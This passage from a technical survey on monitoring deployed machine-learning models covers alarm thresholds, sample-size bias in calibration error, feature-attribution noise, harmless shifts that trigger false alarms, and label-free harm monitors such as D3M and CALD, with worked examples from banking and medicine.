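A monitor based on attribution rankings could also have been misleading, because it would have been more likely to raise an alarm for the models that held up than for those that failed. In the models that failed, the top feature's attribution grew to 4.5 times its old size, but the feature still ranked first. In the models that held up, the ranking changed considerably, and the attributions of several features grew 10 to 20 times.

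## Alarm thresholds, sample size and noise

A monitor's reading varies from week to week even when the model and the data distribution stay the same. The operator has to decide how large a change, or how long a run of small ones, should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold gives earlier warning of accuracy loss but produces more false alarms.

### Adding up small changes

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as Amazon's alert when NDCG falls below 0.90. It is applied to each reading separately, so a small decline that lasts for months may never trigger it.

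A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds the deviations together:

$$U_i=\max(0,\;U_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-K)$$

Here $x_i$ is the new reading and $\mu_0$ is its normal level. $K$ is an allowance for noise, usually half the smallest change the operator wants to detect quickly. An alarm goes off when $U$ exceeds a limit $H$.

Suppose a bank records each week how many points its classifier's average confidence is below the old level. The normal reading is 0 and the bank wants to detect a drop of 2 points, so $K$ is 1. It sets $H$ at 4. The first five readings are 1.5, 2.5, 0.5, 3 and 2. After two weeks the sum is 2.0, and the third reading changes it to

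$$\max(0,\;2.0+0.5-0-1)=1.5.$$

The sum then rises to 3.5 and 4.5, so the alarm goes off in week five. A fixed threshold of 4 points would not have triggered an alarm, because no single reading was above 3.

The Page–Hinkley test, which Szandala and Raczkowski used on graphs, keeps a running sum of $x_i-\mu_0-K$ and subtracts the lowest value it has reached. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that this is mathematically the same as CUSUM. But drift-detection researchers often replace the fixed $\mu_0$ with the average of all readings so far, including the current one. A gradual decline then shifts that average too, which can delay the alarm.

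### A chart for calibration

Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM chart for calibration. Each new outcome adds

$$W_t=\log\frac{\text{probability of the outcome if the model is miscalibrated}}{\text{probability of the outcome if it is calibrated}}$$

to the sum, which again can't fall below zero. The operator must say in advance what kind of miscalibration to look for. Suppose the bank looks for fraud odds at half their predicted value. A payment with a score of 0.7 would then have a true fraud probability of 0.54. If it turns out to be genuine, the sum rises by $\log(0.46/0.30)=0.43$. If it is fraudulent, the sum falls by 0.26.

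The limit changes with the scores that arrive. At each step, a program simulates thousands of outcomes as if the scores were correct and updates a sum for each. It sets the limit so that only a small share of the sums, such as 0.5%, exceed it, and carries only the remaining sums forward. The chance of a false alarm is then the same at every step.

With that share at 0.5%, a false alarm should come every 200 steps on average. In simulations with calibrated predictions, the average was between 205 and 234 steps. With miscalibrated predictions, the alarm came after 14 to 43 steps on average. However, a tenth of the calibrated runs had a false alarm within 26 to 41 steps, so an early alarm doesn't prove that calibration has changed. The simulated miscalibration was exactly the kind that each chart was designed to detect.

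Franck and colleagues then tested the chart on a network that distinguishes photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. They trained and recalibrated the network without any birds or airplanes. The chart gave no alarm over 8,000 familiar images and raised one after 47 images of birds and airplanes. Charts set to detect miscalibration in the wrong direction never raised an alarm. The switch to the new images was abrupt, so accuracy probably fell with the first of them, which makes the 47 images a detection delay rather than a lead time. The chart also needs the true class of each image as soon as the network has classified it, and a lender could not supply true outcomes that quickly.

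### Checking every day

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant to be used once. An operator who ran one every day on fresh data would almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares several detectors on streams without drift, taken from systems in which a language model grades outputs. A repeated test on a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

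Some newer tests remain valid however often the operator checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, divides all of it among the possible results. The payouts are fair if nothing has changed, so the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. If the alarm goes off at 20 units, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if monitoring never ends.

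*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold and Henzi, 2021) uses this idea to test whether forecasts are calibrated. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests whether calibration has changed, so a model that was always miscalibrated doesn't set off the alarm. The method finds where each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution, then ranks that position among all the earlier ones. If calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets on the ranks that have recently been more common.

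This protection makes late changes harder to detect. Farran's monitor spreads its starting money over bets starting at every possible time, with smaller stakes on later ones. A bet starting at the 1,000th observation would have to grow about 20-million-fold to set off the alarm on its own. The signal also fades as observations made after the change join the ones used for comparison. In Farran's tests on artificial regression data, the monitor detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but took much longer when only part of the input space had changed.

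The delay was smaller in *What Changed?* (2026), where a betting test gave no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect drift. The test's false-alarm guarantee covers only the period up to the first alarm, so an operator who restarts the monitor after each alarm has to divide the permitted error among the restarts.

When people can label a few cases quickly, a monitor can test performance directly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a monitor that combines a few human labels per batch with many cheaper, less reliable ones. This monitor limits the chance of a false alarm over any number of batches, if each batch has enough human labels.

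### A smaller sample looks less calibrated

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. In any bin, the observed rate will be slightly above or below the predicted one by chance, and ECE counts both as errors. With $M$ bins of equal size, $n$ cases and a true rate of about $r$ in every bin, the average result is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

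With ten bins and true rates near 0.8, this gives an ECE of 0.045 for 500 cases and 0.014 for 5,000. If a bank tests a model on 5,000 payments and then monitors it on 500 a week, its ECE will roughly triple even though nothing has changed. An alarm set at 0.03 would probably go off in the first week.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, showed this effect on records of heart attack patients. They measured calibration with an index like ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. They tested a well-calibrated model trained on 8,830 patients and a miscalibrated one trained on only 500, using random samples from the same 32,000 other patients for both. The table gives the average index, multiplied by 1,000.

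| Patients in the test | Good model | Good model, corrected | Poor model | Poor model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| 32,000 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

On 500 patients, the good model scored 13.0, hardly above the 12.0 expected from a perfectly calibrated model. The correction shrinks the whole error curve by one factor, chosen so that the smaller curve plus noise would give the observed index. It removed most of the bias for the good model, but in simulations it sometimes overcorrected when the real error was large. An operator can avoid much of the problem by comparing samples of equal size. Similarly, a model will look less well calibrated on a small group of people than on a large one, even if it is equally well calibrated for both.

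Equal sample sizes don't fully remove the bias, because the bias also depends on accuracy, as Minderer and colleagues note. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated model with 500 test cases has an average measured ECE of about 0.025 at 95% accuracy and 0.045 at 80%. Lower accuracy can therefore raise measured ECE, so a rise isn't always an early warning.

Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which adds noise, but using too few can hide real calibration errors. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with sample size.

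When the real calibration error is large, the bias matters less than the variation between samples. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.263 on samples of 50 sentences and 0.240 on samples of 500. The standard deviation fell much more, from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 figure understates the variation, because the samples of 500 all came from the same 771 sentences and overlapped heavily.

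### How many labels an alarm needs

A real change can also be too small to distinguish from noise. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\Delta$, the number of labels needed is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_0+0.84\,\sigma_1}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations for a single case before and after the change. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% takes about 1,470 labels.

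Detecting a calibration change can take far fewer labels. When the share of fraud among the bank's payments fell from 50% to 30%, the average score fell only to 0.42. Detecting the gap between that average and the actual fraud rate of 0.30 takes about 60 labels. It would take about 100 if every payment scored 0.42. Scores that differ between payments explain part of the variation in outcomes, which leaves less noise.

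Most of the advantage comes from the gap being 12 points instead of 2. With the same scores, detecting a two-point calibration gap would take about 2,300 labels. Calibration is easier to monitor only when it changes more than accuracy does. This happens when scores drift while the true rates stay fixed, as in the earlier example of evenly spread scores. If those scores all rise by 0.1, the average gap is ten points but accuracy falls only from 75% to 74%. The bank could detect the gap with about 100 labels but would need almost 12,000 to detect the fall in accuracy.

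These figures are for the average gap, which is less noisy than ECE because chance errors in different bins can cancel. Even if the bank's four-score classifier were perfectly calibrated, noise would give it an ECE of about 0.08 on 60 payments. Real errors can also cancel in the average gap, so it would miss a model whose high scores were too high and whose low scores were too low.

The labels must also be a fair sample, which a lender's first 60 would not be, because they would all be defaults.

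### Twenty features, one false alarm

Monitoring features separately adds up false alarms in the same way as FMMO's four checks, but there are usually more features than checks. With 20 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so with 20 tests and a 5% limit, each test gets a rate of 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes each test less sensitive. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a change in one feature, the operator needs nearly twice as many cases.

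Some popular thresholds don't depend on sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, used the population stability index (PSI) with a common alarm threshold of 0.2 to monitor public income data over 30 simulated days without drift. The alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two days with 200.

Without drift, PSI averages roughly the number of ranges minus one, divided by the number of new cases. For ten ranges and 50 cases, that is 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.2, so with 14 features, at least one will exceed the threshold almost every day. At 150 cases the average is only 0.06, so the alarms on those 12 days need another explanation. A likely cause is ranges that happened to contain no cases, which raise PSI sharply.

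Singh's results for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test are harder to interpret because the number of false alarms was the same, and very low, with and without the Bonferroni correction. The software may already have applied a correction in the uncorrected version.

### Noise from the explainer

Attribution monitors have another source of noise, the random choice of background cases used as reference data. Averaging over more payments doesn't remove it. Many SHAP programs use only 100 background cases. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. With 100 background cases, that average is typically off by a tenth of the feature's standard deviation, whereas averaging over 5,000 payments leaves a sampling error of only 0.014 standard deviations.

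If the program draws new background cases every week, attributions will seem to drift. A larger background sample reduces this effect. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), which used intensive care records, increased the sample from 100 to 1,000 cases. The variance of the attributions fell to about a fourteenth for age, but only to a fifth for heart rate.

Feature rankings are especially sensitive to noise. Hwang and colleagues repeatedly explained the same predictions from an unchanged model, using 100 background cases. On Give Me Some Credit, a public lending dataset, two runs disagreed about an applicant's most important feature 42.9% of the time for one type of neural network. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place about 96% of the time. The attribution values changed little in all the tests, so a monitor that measures distances between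 them would be less affected than one that compares rankings.

A more stable explainer may also measure something different. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background cases with a weighted set of typical ones chosen by a clustering method, and repeated runs then agreed much better. On the lending data, however, the attributions were three to eight times as far from those computed with all the training data. An operator who made this switch would have to recompute the old attributions to avoid mistaking the switch for drift.

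### When harm is rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose harm begins in 2% of weeks, or about once a year. The monitor detects it 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, there are 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.90}{0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.05}=0.27.$$

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise this share to 65%. The operator could also wait for a second alarm the following week. If the errors in the two weeks were independent, 87% of the double alarms would be real, but the monitor would detect only 81% of the harm and give a week less warning. The errors are often not independent, though, and if both readings use the same faulty background sample or overlapping data, the second alarm adds little evidence.

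### Measured trade-offs

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested these trade-offs on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased requests or known attempts to get around safety rules. A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first scores in the stream. The experiment covered 800 combinations of classifier, new prompt type, window size and random seed.

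In 694 of the 800 streams, the alarm came after the new prompts began and a matching stream without new prompts stayed quiet. The other 106 streams also raised an alarm, but either it came before the new prompts began or the matching stream raised one too. False-alarm rates on the matching streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. These rates may be too low because some of the same prompts were used to set the thresholds. Alarms came after an average of 40 prompts with the smaller window and 46 with the larger one.

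Leong's test measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the old ones were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by giving the new prompts high scores.

The thresholds also depended on the harmless prompts used to set them. Leong set a threshold on one source of harmless prompts, then added other harmless material, including creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and resetting the threshold on the mixed material lowered it to 2.6%. The KS test also detected changes more often with a larger reference sample. When harmful prompts gradually grew to 30% of the stream, it detected the change in 13 of 30 streams with a reference of 100 scores, and in all 30 with a reference of 500.

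CUSUM was better than the KS test at detecting small, lasting changes. In simulations, it reliably detected a stream in which 4% of the scores came from harmful prompts, although this took about 930 prompts. The KS test needed 20%. But CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed harmless material was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection and tested them on two others. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They ran shift detectors on the new photographs in windows of 16, 32 or 64, and the detectors generally caught the shift more often with larger windows. One test did well even with 16 photographs, while another rarely detected the shift with small windows.

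Almansour and Tonguz timed the detectors' calculations but not the wait to collect a window of photographs. A drone that takes a photograph every ten seconds needs almost 11 minutes to fill a window of 64, far longer than the calculation takes. Almansour and Tonguz also don't report how often the detectors raised an alarm on windows of familiar photographs, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have had a perfect score. Accuracy was lower from the first new photograph, so no detector could have given a warning before the loss began.

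### Scoring a timed warning

To measure warning time fairly, a study has to define the harm before looking at the alarms. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) is a useful example, although it concerns networks during training rather than deployed classifiers. The networks sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Each training image had a colored pixel that revealed its group, and Monin tried to predict when a network would begin to do worse on images without the pixel.

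Harm began when accuracy on the two kinds of image first differed by more than five points, if the gap also exceeded five points in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. This second condition keeps brief fluctuations from counting as harm. A warning was correct if harm began within the next 200 steps. The predictor used only measurements from training, such as confidence and the size of the network's updates.

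Monin also ran the predictor on networks that never reached the harm event. With only the current measurements, it gave false warnings 75% to 82% of the time. When it also used averages, variation and trends over the last 100 steps, the rate fell to about 3%. Two of the three groups of such networks contained only six and ten networks.

Another control tested whether the training step alone could predict harm, and it could not. This check was needed because a predictor could seem to work just by learning that harm usually comes late in training. An alarm on a deployed model could seem to work for a similar reason, since almost any alarm will eventually be followed by some loss of accuracy.

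The full predictor was right 74% of the time on new networks of the same type. But half of the test periods came shortly before harm, far more than an operator would see in normal use, where a larger share of the predictor's warnings would be false.

Comparing two detectors requires equal false-alarm rates, because a detector can seem faster just by going off more often. *What Changed?* therefore tests each detector twice, once with its default settings and once with its sensitivity reduced until it raises no false alarms on streams without drift.

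Evaluations also need to compare alarms with randomly timed ones, because a longer horizon makes more alarms correct by chance. If harm begins in 2% of weeks and an alarm counts as correct when harm follows within 26 weeks, about 41% of randomly timed alarms would be correct. With a four-week horizon, about 8% would be.

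## Harmless changes that trigger alarms, and tests built to ignore them

A real change in scores or attributions, not just noise, can trigger a false alarm if accuracy stays the same. A larger sample would only confirm the change. An operator can look for the cause of each such alarm, or replace the monitor with a test that responds to errors and ignores other changes.

### Rarer fraud, easier cases and the flu season

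When the share of fraud among the bank's payments fell from 50% to 30%, accuracy stayed at 80%. But the average score fell by eight points, and the version of ECE that compares scores with the fraud rate rose to 0.12. A calibration alarm and a score monitor could both go off. Average attributions would change along with the average score.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a similar example with two well-separated classes. When one class shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%, the accuracy of the best classifier for the old mix falls only from 97.9% to 97.0%. If the classes overlap, a change in class frequencies can reduce accuracy much more. A classifier designed for a 25% share of positives is wrong on 13% of cases at that share and on 26% if the share rises to 75%. If the share falls to 10%, its error rate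 drops to 9%.

The bank can check for this cause by calculating the expected accuracy from numbers it already has. It knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from old labelled payments, and it can estimate the new share of fraud from the scores. The expected accuracy is still 80%. This calculation is valid only if fraudulent payments still look the way they did. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) makes the same assumption and studies how to detect a change in class frequencies quickly without labels.

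Inputs can also move to regions that the model handles well. Suppose the bank's first filter passes on fewer ambiguous payments, so that 80% of the payments the model receives score 0.1 or 0.9. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, but a test that compares old and new scores still raises an alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* reports a case like this on Adult Income, a public census dataset. Accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the new population, but an alarm based on the highest class probability went off every time.

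The direction of the change is a useful clue. The bank's average confidence rises to 86% along with accuracy, so a confidence-based estimate would correctly show an improvement. But the supply-chain models Lee studied also grew more confident as they failed, so the bank would still need some labels to confirm the improvement.

Seasonal changes can set off input and attribution monitors every year. The Southampton admission model relied more on respiration rate in December 2019, probably because of flu, but its AUROC remained steady. Comparing December with the previous December would avoid many of these alarms, but it requires at least a year of records and would hide a drop in performance that recurs every winter. Besides changing the number of patients, flu may also cause different symptoms because of mutations and partly effective vaccines, as Podkopaev and Ramdas point out.

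### Changed features, models and labels

An attribution alarm can go off because a model has switched between two equally good features. The bank's classifier did this when fraudsters hid one sign of fraud, and it lost no accuracy for months. Testing the classifier on old labelled payments with the hidden sign deleted shows whether it stays accurate without that sign. To find out whether the remaining sign still indicates fraud, the bank needs labels for some new payments that have only the remaining sign.

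Replacing the model can also trigger a false alarm if the monitor keeps the old model's baseline. In a credit-scoring pilot, researchers trained a random forest on a benchmark dataset, then altered the data to imitate changes in applicants, changes in what predicts creditworthiness, and noise. They retrained the forest on the altered data and generated explanations of both versions' predictions for the same unseen applicants. The two versions were about equally accurate, but their explanations ranked and weighted the features differently.

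The applicants were the same, so the difference must have come from the models. But the altered data may not have caused it, because Caraker and colleagues found that retraining on unchanged data can also reorder the features. An operator can measure this effect by retraining a model on the old data and computing its feature attributions for the same cases.

A change in how labels are coded affects only the signals that use labels. Suppose a hospital starts recording milder infections as sepsis. The patients and the scores stay the same, but the model now appears to underestimate the risk, and its measured accuracy may fall too. A change like this may explain the shifting sepsis curves at the German hospitals. Confidence and attributions don't change, but they wouldn't change under pure concept drift either, so they can't distinguish the two causes.

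A better check is to apply the new coding rules to a sample of old records. If more of those records then count as sepsis, at least part of the change comes from the coding. The alarm is then false if the hospital still wants to predict sepsis by the old definition, but the model needs an update if the hospital wants to use the new one.

### A harmless shift for one fraud model

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi looked for a case in which the inputs shift but their relation to fraud stays the same. The study used a public dataset of transactions in time order, training on the first 60% and splitting the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution in the later windows, although with so many transactions even tiny shifts are significant. A random forest trained on the early data showed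 no significant drop in AUROC in any window, so for that model an alarm based on the inputs would have been false.

But the explanations in the study are for a different model, an isolation forest, which learns without fraud labels and flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. That model did get worse between the first and last windows. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. Fraud became about 13% rarer over that period, which lowers both measures but probably explains only a small part of the drop. The same shift therefore harmed this model but not the other.

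The evidence that the relation between inputs and fraud stayed the same is also weak. Ozechi tested whether adding the fraud labels helped a classifier distinguish early from late transactions, and it did not. Only 3% to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent, so even a large change in the pattern of fraud would hardly have affected this test.

Ozechi also tracked fidelity, meaning how well an explanation identifies the features that drive the model's score. The test sets the explanation's five top-ranked features to their median values and measures how much the score changes. For the original isolation forest, the average change was 3.5% in the first window and 3.2% in the last, a relative fall of 9%.

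Ozechi attributes this decline to drift, but an isolation forest trained only on the last window also had its lowest fidelity in that window. The later transactions may be harder to explain, whichever model scores them.

The attributions changed little. The top five features' share of the total fell from 18% to 17%, and the feature rankings in neighbouring windows had a correlation above 0.8. A monitor tracking either figure might not have raised an alarm, even as one measure of the detector's performance almost halved.

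Ozechi then applied the original model's explanations to newer models, each retrained on all the data so far. Replacing the features ranked highest in the original explanations changed the new models' scores 72% to 77% as much as replacing those ranked highest in the new models' own explanations. This gap was already present in the first window and didn't grow, so it probably comes more from the change of model than from the drift.

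### Testing the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid harmless alarms by testing the error rate directly. Their method needs a labelled sample of old cases and the true labels of new ones, though these may arrive late. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the old error rate, $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The lower bound remains valid however often the operator checks it. If the error rate never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

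This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept drift, as long as the cases are independent and the measure of error has a fixed maximum, as accuracy and the Brier score do.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tolerated a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it probably looks like the mildest of the distortions to a person. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and tracked the coverage of prediction sets. Only the heaviest fog consistently lowered coverage by more than the tolerated five points.

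Tests built to ignore harmless changes are slower to raise an alarm, even when labels arrive immediately. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 old labelled cases, uncertainty about the old error rate alone added about 2.5 points to the alarm threshold. Averaging errors over the whole period since deployment adds further delay. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 20% of those that follow, with a tolerance of five points. The average doesn't reach 15% until another 1,000 cases have passed. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a variant that avoids this problem by starting a new test at every step. Its guarantee is weaker, because it limits how often false alarms occur on average instead of the chance of ever having one.

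### Making a few labels go further

When labels are expensive, a second model can supply guesses for the cases that have none. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine $N$ such guesses with $n$ true labels:

$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i\bigr)$$

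Here $\ell$ is the deployed model's error according to the true label, and $\tilde\ell$ is its error according to the guess. Suppose that, according to the guesses, the model is wrong on 8% of 1,500 unlabelled cases and on 7 of 100 labelled cases. According to the true labels, it is wrong on 12 of those 100. The guesses therefore understate the error rate on the labelled cases by 5 percentage points, and adding these to the 8% gives an estimated error rate of 13%.

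The correction removes the bias of the guesses on average, however poor they are, so the false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about the second model. Poor guesses only make the estimate noisier. To limit that noise, the full method weights the guesses based on earlier data and can set the weight to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step while they gradually added noise to the images. The average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method using only labels did so at about step 800, and a method without labels raised no alarm during the test. In a second test, on a language model that answers questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530.

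The guesses therefore shortened a delay of 200 or more steps by 30 or 40. The researchers also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms. The method can't help a lender whose recent loans have no outcomes yet, because the few true labels it needs must come from current cases.

### Predicting errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with an error estimator, a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error from the inputs. They train it on old labelled cases, then choose a threshold so that most cases with a predicted error above it have high actual errors. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of new cases whose predicted error is above the threshold.

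Suppose the estimator flags 20% of the bank's old payments, but the classifier's error was small in a fifth of those, or 4% of all payments. Later it flags 30% of new payments. The monitor subtracts the old 4% and estimates that at least 26% of new payments have high errors, up from 16% of old ones. A real alarm also needs a margin for uncertainty.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on that 4% not growing. If the ten extra points are all payments that look difficult but the classifier gets right, the alarm is false. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption doesn't always hold exactly, but found only small violations in their tests.

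Their estimators predicted the size of an error poorly, explaining only 10% to 26% of its variation on tabular data. But the threshold only requires ranking cases by likely error, which is easier. On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

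Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier for each US state on 2014 census data and tested it on the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

Another approach is to look for new cases on which equally good models would disagree. If several models fit the old data but give different answers for a new case, the old data don't determine which answer is right. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a method they call D3M. The final layer of their network produces a distribution of possible outputs for each case. A program draws many alternative sets of predictions for a batch of $m$ cases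 and records the largest disagreement with the model's usual predictions:

$$\phi=\max_k\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\bigr]$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the usual prediction for case $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction in set $k$. The alarm goes off when $\phi$ exceeds its value in, say, 90% of batches of old data. The monitor needs neither new labels nor the original training data once the model is in use.

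Nguyen and colleagues prove limits on false and missed alarms for an idealized version of their test that searches all models with low error on the old data. The working version only samples alternatives. The proof also assumes the relation between inputs and labels is fixed. Under its definition, a shift is harmful if some alternative model disagrees with the deployed model more on the new data than on the old, but disagreement doesn't mean the deployed model is wrong. For very flexible models, most shifts would count as harmful, so the limit on false alarms would apply to few shifts.

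The results on hospital records are more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell. According to the project's website, monitors that measured the distance between old and new data raised many alarms, while D3M raised few. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, performance fell and D3M's detection rate rose with the share of older patients.

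D3M misses many harmful shifts when batches are small. On heart-disease data from different hospitals, it detected 38% of them with ten cases per batch and 69% with 50. Even with 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between repeated runs, so two operators who set up the same monitor could get very different results.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns from millions of artificial datasets and can then classify rows of a new table without further training, given labelled rows as examples. *When to Trust a PFN* presents CALD, a harm monitor for these models that works in four steps.

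1. Set aside some old labelled cases as an anchor.
2. Briefly retrain the model's final layers to stay correct on the anchor while contradicting the model's own predictions on a new, unlabelled batch.
3. Measure the remaining loss on the anchor.
4. Compare it with the losses from the same procedure on batches of old data, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

The model is trained to contradict the predictions on a batch while still doing well on the anchor cases. If the batch is familiar, these goals conflict, because contradicting the predictions also worsens the model's answers on similar anchor cases. The model can achieve both on an unfamiliar batch, so a low loss is a warning.

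If nothing has shifted, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha+1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level and $K$ is the number of comparison batches. With a level of 5% and 50 batches, the limit is about 7%. This limit doesn't apply to harmless shifts. It also doesn't cover the paper's main results, because the researchers chose the learning rate using data they knew had shifted. They report that a fixed rate, which avoids this problem, gave similar detection on average.

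The main test covered 14 shifts, and the researchers classed a fall in accuracy of up to 4.8 points as harmless. The table shows how often each alarm went off on the seven harmless shifts. CALD appears twice because the researchers applied it to two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy, in points | Highest class probability | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
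| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 36% | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 22% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 45% | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables (census income) | −3.1 | 47% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | −4.5 | 37% | 73% | 3% |

On harmless shifts, the average false-alarm rates were 55% for the simple confidence alarm, 53% for CALD with TabPFN and 43% for CALD with TabICL. On the seven harmful shifts, the average detection rates were 95%, 77% and 95%, respectively. CALD with TabICL therefore detected as much harm as the confidence alarm with somewhat fewer false alarms, but the TabPFN version missed more harm and raised almost as many false alarms. The paper describes CALD as markedly more resilient to harmless shifts, partly because it often quotes the better of the two versions for each dataset,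 but an operator would have to choose one in advance.

Some of these alarms would be correct under a stricter standard. A lender with a three-point limit would count the last three shifts in the table as harmful.

The researchers consider some false alarms unavoidable for this type of monitor. CALD responds wherever the inputs have shifted, and without new labels it can't detect whether more of them now fall where the model makes mistakes.

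### Connecting a shift to its cost

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, write that it is unclear when attribution monitoring can reliably signal a real loss of performance. Their method, explanatory performance estimation, estimates the change in performance and divides it among the features that shifted. It first pairs each new case with a similar old one, minimizing the total distance across all pairs. It then replaces some of the new case's values with those of the old case and records how the model's output changes.

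Suppose a data supplier stops sending incomes to a lender, so the field reads zero, and applicants are also slightly older than before. A new applicant has a score of 0.40, and the matching old applicant had 0.10. If only income had changed, the score would be 0.35, and if only age had changed, it would still be 0.10. Averaging over both orders gives the contribution of income:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.35-0.10)+(0.40-0.10)\bigr]=0.275.$$

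Age contributes the remaining 0.025. Dividing the estimated loss the same way shows how much each shift adds to it. In this case, the lender should repair the data feed instead of retraining the model. A feature that shifts without affecting the model's output gets a contribution of zero, so it wouldn't trigger a false alarm.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how often a new case and its old partner have the same outcome. A shared outcome is plausible when a faulty sensor or data feed has altered the records. But if the new applicants are a different group of people, they may fail to repay their loans even though their partners repaid theirs.

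### What a labelled sample adds, and when it misleads

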